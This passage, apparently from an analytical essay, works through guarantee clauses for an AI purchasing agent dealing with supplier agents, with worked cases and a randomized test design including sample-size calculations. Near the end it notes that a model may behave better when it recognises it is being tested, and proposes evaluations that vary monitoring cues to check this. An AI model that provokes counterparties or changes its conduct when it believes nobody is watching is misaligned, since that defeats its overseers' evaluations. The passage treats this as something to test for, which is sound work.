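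3. The reserve agent pays 80 percent of the resulting loss, up to 160 in total. It pays nothing towards a higher price or any other concession to the supplier.
4. The purchasing agent has no cover if, in the 14 days before the collapse, it or anyone acting for it asked for a lower price, threatened to cancel or paid late. Answering a question from the supplier does not count as asking. The agent must also have confirmed the supplier's stock before ordering.
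5. A shared log of messages, orders, deliveries and payments decides whether clauses 2 to 4 apply. Each company signs its own entries, and neither can change them afterwards.
6. If the log shows a valid claim, the reserve agent pays half at once. A treasury officer checks the log and releases the rest within one working day. The officer may refuse only if the claim fails under clauses 2 to 4.
7. If the two companies' entries conflict, the reserve agent pays half at once, which the purchasing agent keeps. A named arbitrator decides about the rest within ten days.
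8. Only the manufacturer's purchasing manager may release the reserve agent from this promise. A release is final.
9. The supplier's agent receives these terms without the amounts and dates, and a certificate that the fund can meet a claim.

Suppose the supplier's agent demands the price rise of 60 on 10 November. The purchasing agent refuses, and the supplier cancels the order. The loss is 200, and the log shows that the purchasing agent checked the stock and did nothing that clause 4 excludes. The reserve agent pays 80 at once and another 80 the next day, and the purchasing agent bears the remaining 40. The manufacturer has still lost 200. The guarantee benefits the manufacturer by deterring suppliers from making such demands, so it isn't working if claims like this are common.

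In the second case, the purchasing agent asks for the discount on 10 November, and the supplier ends the contract two days later. The request is in the log, so the reserve agent pays nothing and the purchasing agent bears the full 200. As under the earlier conduct condition, an agent that understands clause 4 does better not to ask.

But if the supplier keeps the contract going after the request, clause 4 leaves the purchasing agent without cover until 24 November. The supplier, which has read the clause, can then demand the 60 without fear of a refusal. A longer exclusion would punish the agent more, but it would also give the supplier more time to take advantage.

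The third case is a dispute. A batch of parts arrives late, the purchasing agent withholds payment, and the supplier cancels the remaining orders. The purchasing agent's entries show a missed delivery date, while the supplier's show that the purchasing agent changed the delivery address the day before. Each step was reasonable given what that agent knew, and Reid and colleagues warn that in such cases there may be no single decisive act. A signature doesn't settle the dispute either, because it commits a company to its account of events without proving that the account is true.

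Under clause 7, the reserve agent pays 80 at once, which lets the purchasing agent start buying parts elsewhere, and the arbitrator decides about the other 80. This compromise works only if the arbitrator is fairly accurate. If the supplier could make any attack look like a dispute, the purchasing agent would still refuse the price rise, but only if it expected an honest claim to win the second payment more than 75 percent of the time. If the purchasing agent could make its own provocation look like a dispute, it would ask for the discount if it expected to win the second payment more than 65 percent of the time. The clause can therefore work with an arbitrator who makes quite a few mistakes, but not with one who decides at random.

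Clauses 5 and 7 also need the supplier's cooperation. If the supplier won't sign a shared log, the manufacturer has only its own records, and the supplier has less reason to believe that the purchasing agent's cover will still apply in a dispute.

### A test before deployment

Nobody can tell from the text of a guarantee whether agents will respond to it as the theory predicts, so an operator should first assign guarantees at random, as suggested earlier. Agents like the purchasing agent already exist. Reid and colleagues mention Pactum, whose software negotiates with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. For now, an operator would have to build its own supplier agents, and it should build several kinds because the results will depend on how each one behaves.

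The test should vary two things separately: whether the purchasing agent has a guarantee, and whether the supplier's agent hears that it has one.

| Purchasing agent has a guarantee | Supplier's agent hears of a guarantee | What the group shows |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Behaviour without protection |
| Yes | No | Whether protection alone makes the agent bolder |
| No | Yes | Whether the belief in protection alone deters the supplier |
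| Yes | Yes | The combined effect, as in deployment |

The third group requires telling the supplier's agent something false, so it should be run only in a simulation, not with a real company. The purchasing agent should not be told what the supplier knows, so that the second and fourth groups differ only in the supplier's knowledge. The unprotected agents should also receive a flat payment of 8, which is what the cover is worth on average to an agent that keeps quiet. Otherwise the protected agents would be slightly richer as well as safer.

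The operator should then measure how often the purchasing agent makes a provocative first move, how often the supplier's agent concedes, and the final harm. A provocative first move is one that clause 4 excludes, made before the supplier's agent has made any demand. The supplier's agent concedes when it drops a planned price rise or grants a discount. The final harm is the total loss to both companies, excluding money that passes from one to the other. Whoever classifies the moves shouldn't know which group a run came from.

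All three measures are needed because a guarantee can increase provocation and still be worthwhile. In the purchasing example, each request for a discount costs the manufacturer 25 on average, and each price rise that the supplier drops saves the manufacturer 60. A guarantee that raised the rate of requests by 10 percentage points would still pay for itself if it prevented price rises in just over 4 percent of runs.

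The number of runs depends on the smallest change that the operator wants to detect. Suppose unprotected agents make a provocative first move in 20 percent of runs, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 30 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none, and wants an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. These choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, and the number of runs in each group is

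n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1²

or about 290. The four groups together need about 1,160 runs. Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent would take almost 1,100 runs in each group.

Showing that the supplier's knowledge changes the effect also takes more runs. Suppose the guarantee raises provocation from 20 to 30 percent when the supplier doesn't know about it and has no effect when the supplier does. Detecting the difference between those two effects would take about 540 runs in each group.

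The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Running one scenario 290 times gives a precise estimate for that scenario but little information about others, so the prices, products and wording should vary. Runs that share a market or a supplier's agent may also produce similar results. If runs come in batches of 10 with a correlation of 0.1 within each batch, the operator needs 1.9 times as many, or about 550 in each group.

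Finding no difference would not prove the guarantee safe. If agents made provocative moves in 20 percent of the 290 runs in each group, the data would still be compatible with an increase of up to about 6.5 percentage points. The operator should decide before the test how large an increase it could accept.

An extra group could receive a promise of 160 with no conduct condition. If those agents became bolder and the agents with the full terms didn't, that would justify including the condition. If neither group became bolder, the model may not be responding to the guarantee, and the supplier may have no reason to worry about emboldening it.

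A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Reid and colleagues describe evaluations that change only what the prompt says about monitoring, for example by telling the agent that it is being evaluated or that nobody is watching. Running the test here with both prompts would show whether the purchasing agent provokes suppliers only when it thinks nobody is watching.

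*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the possible damage. After the simulation, the operator could assign guarantees at random among real contracts, starting with small ones and a low ceiling. This stage would be much slower, since a manufacturer that signs 50 contracts a month would need almost a year to fill two groups of 290.
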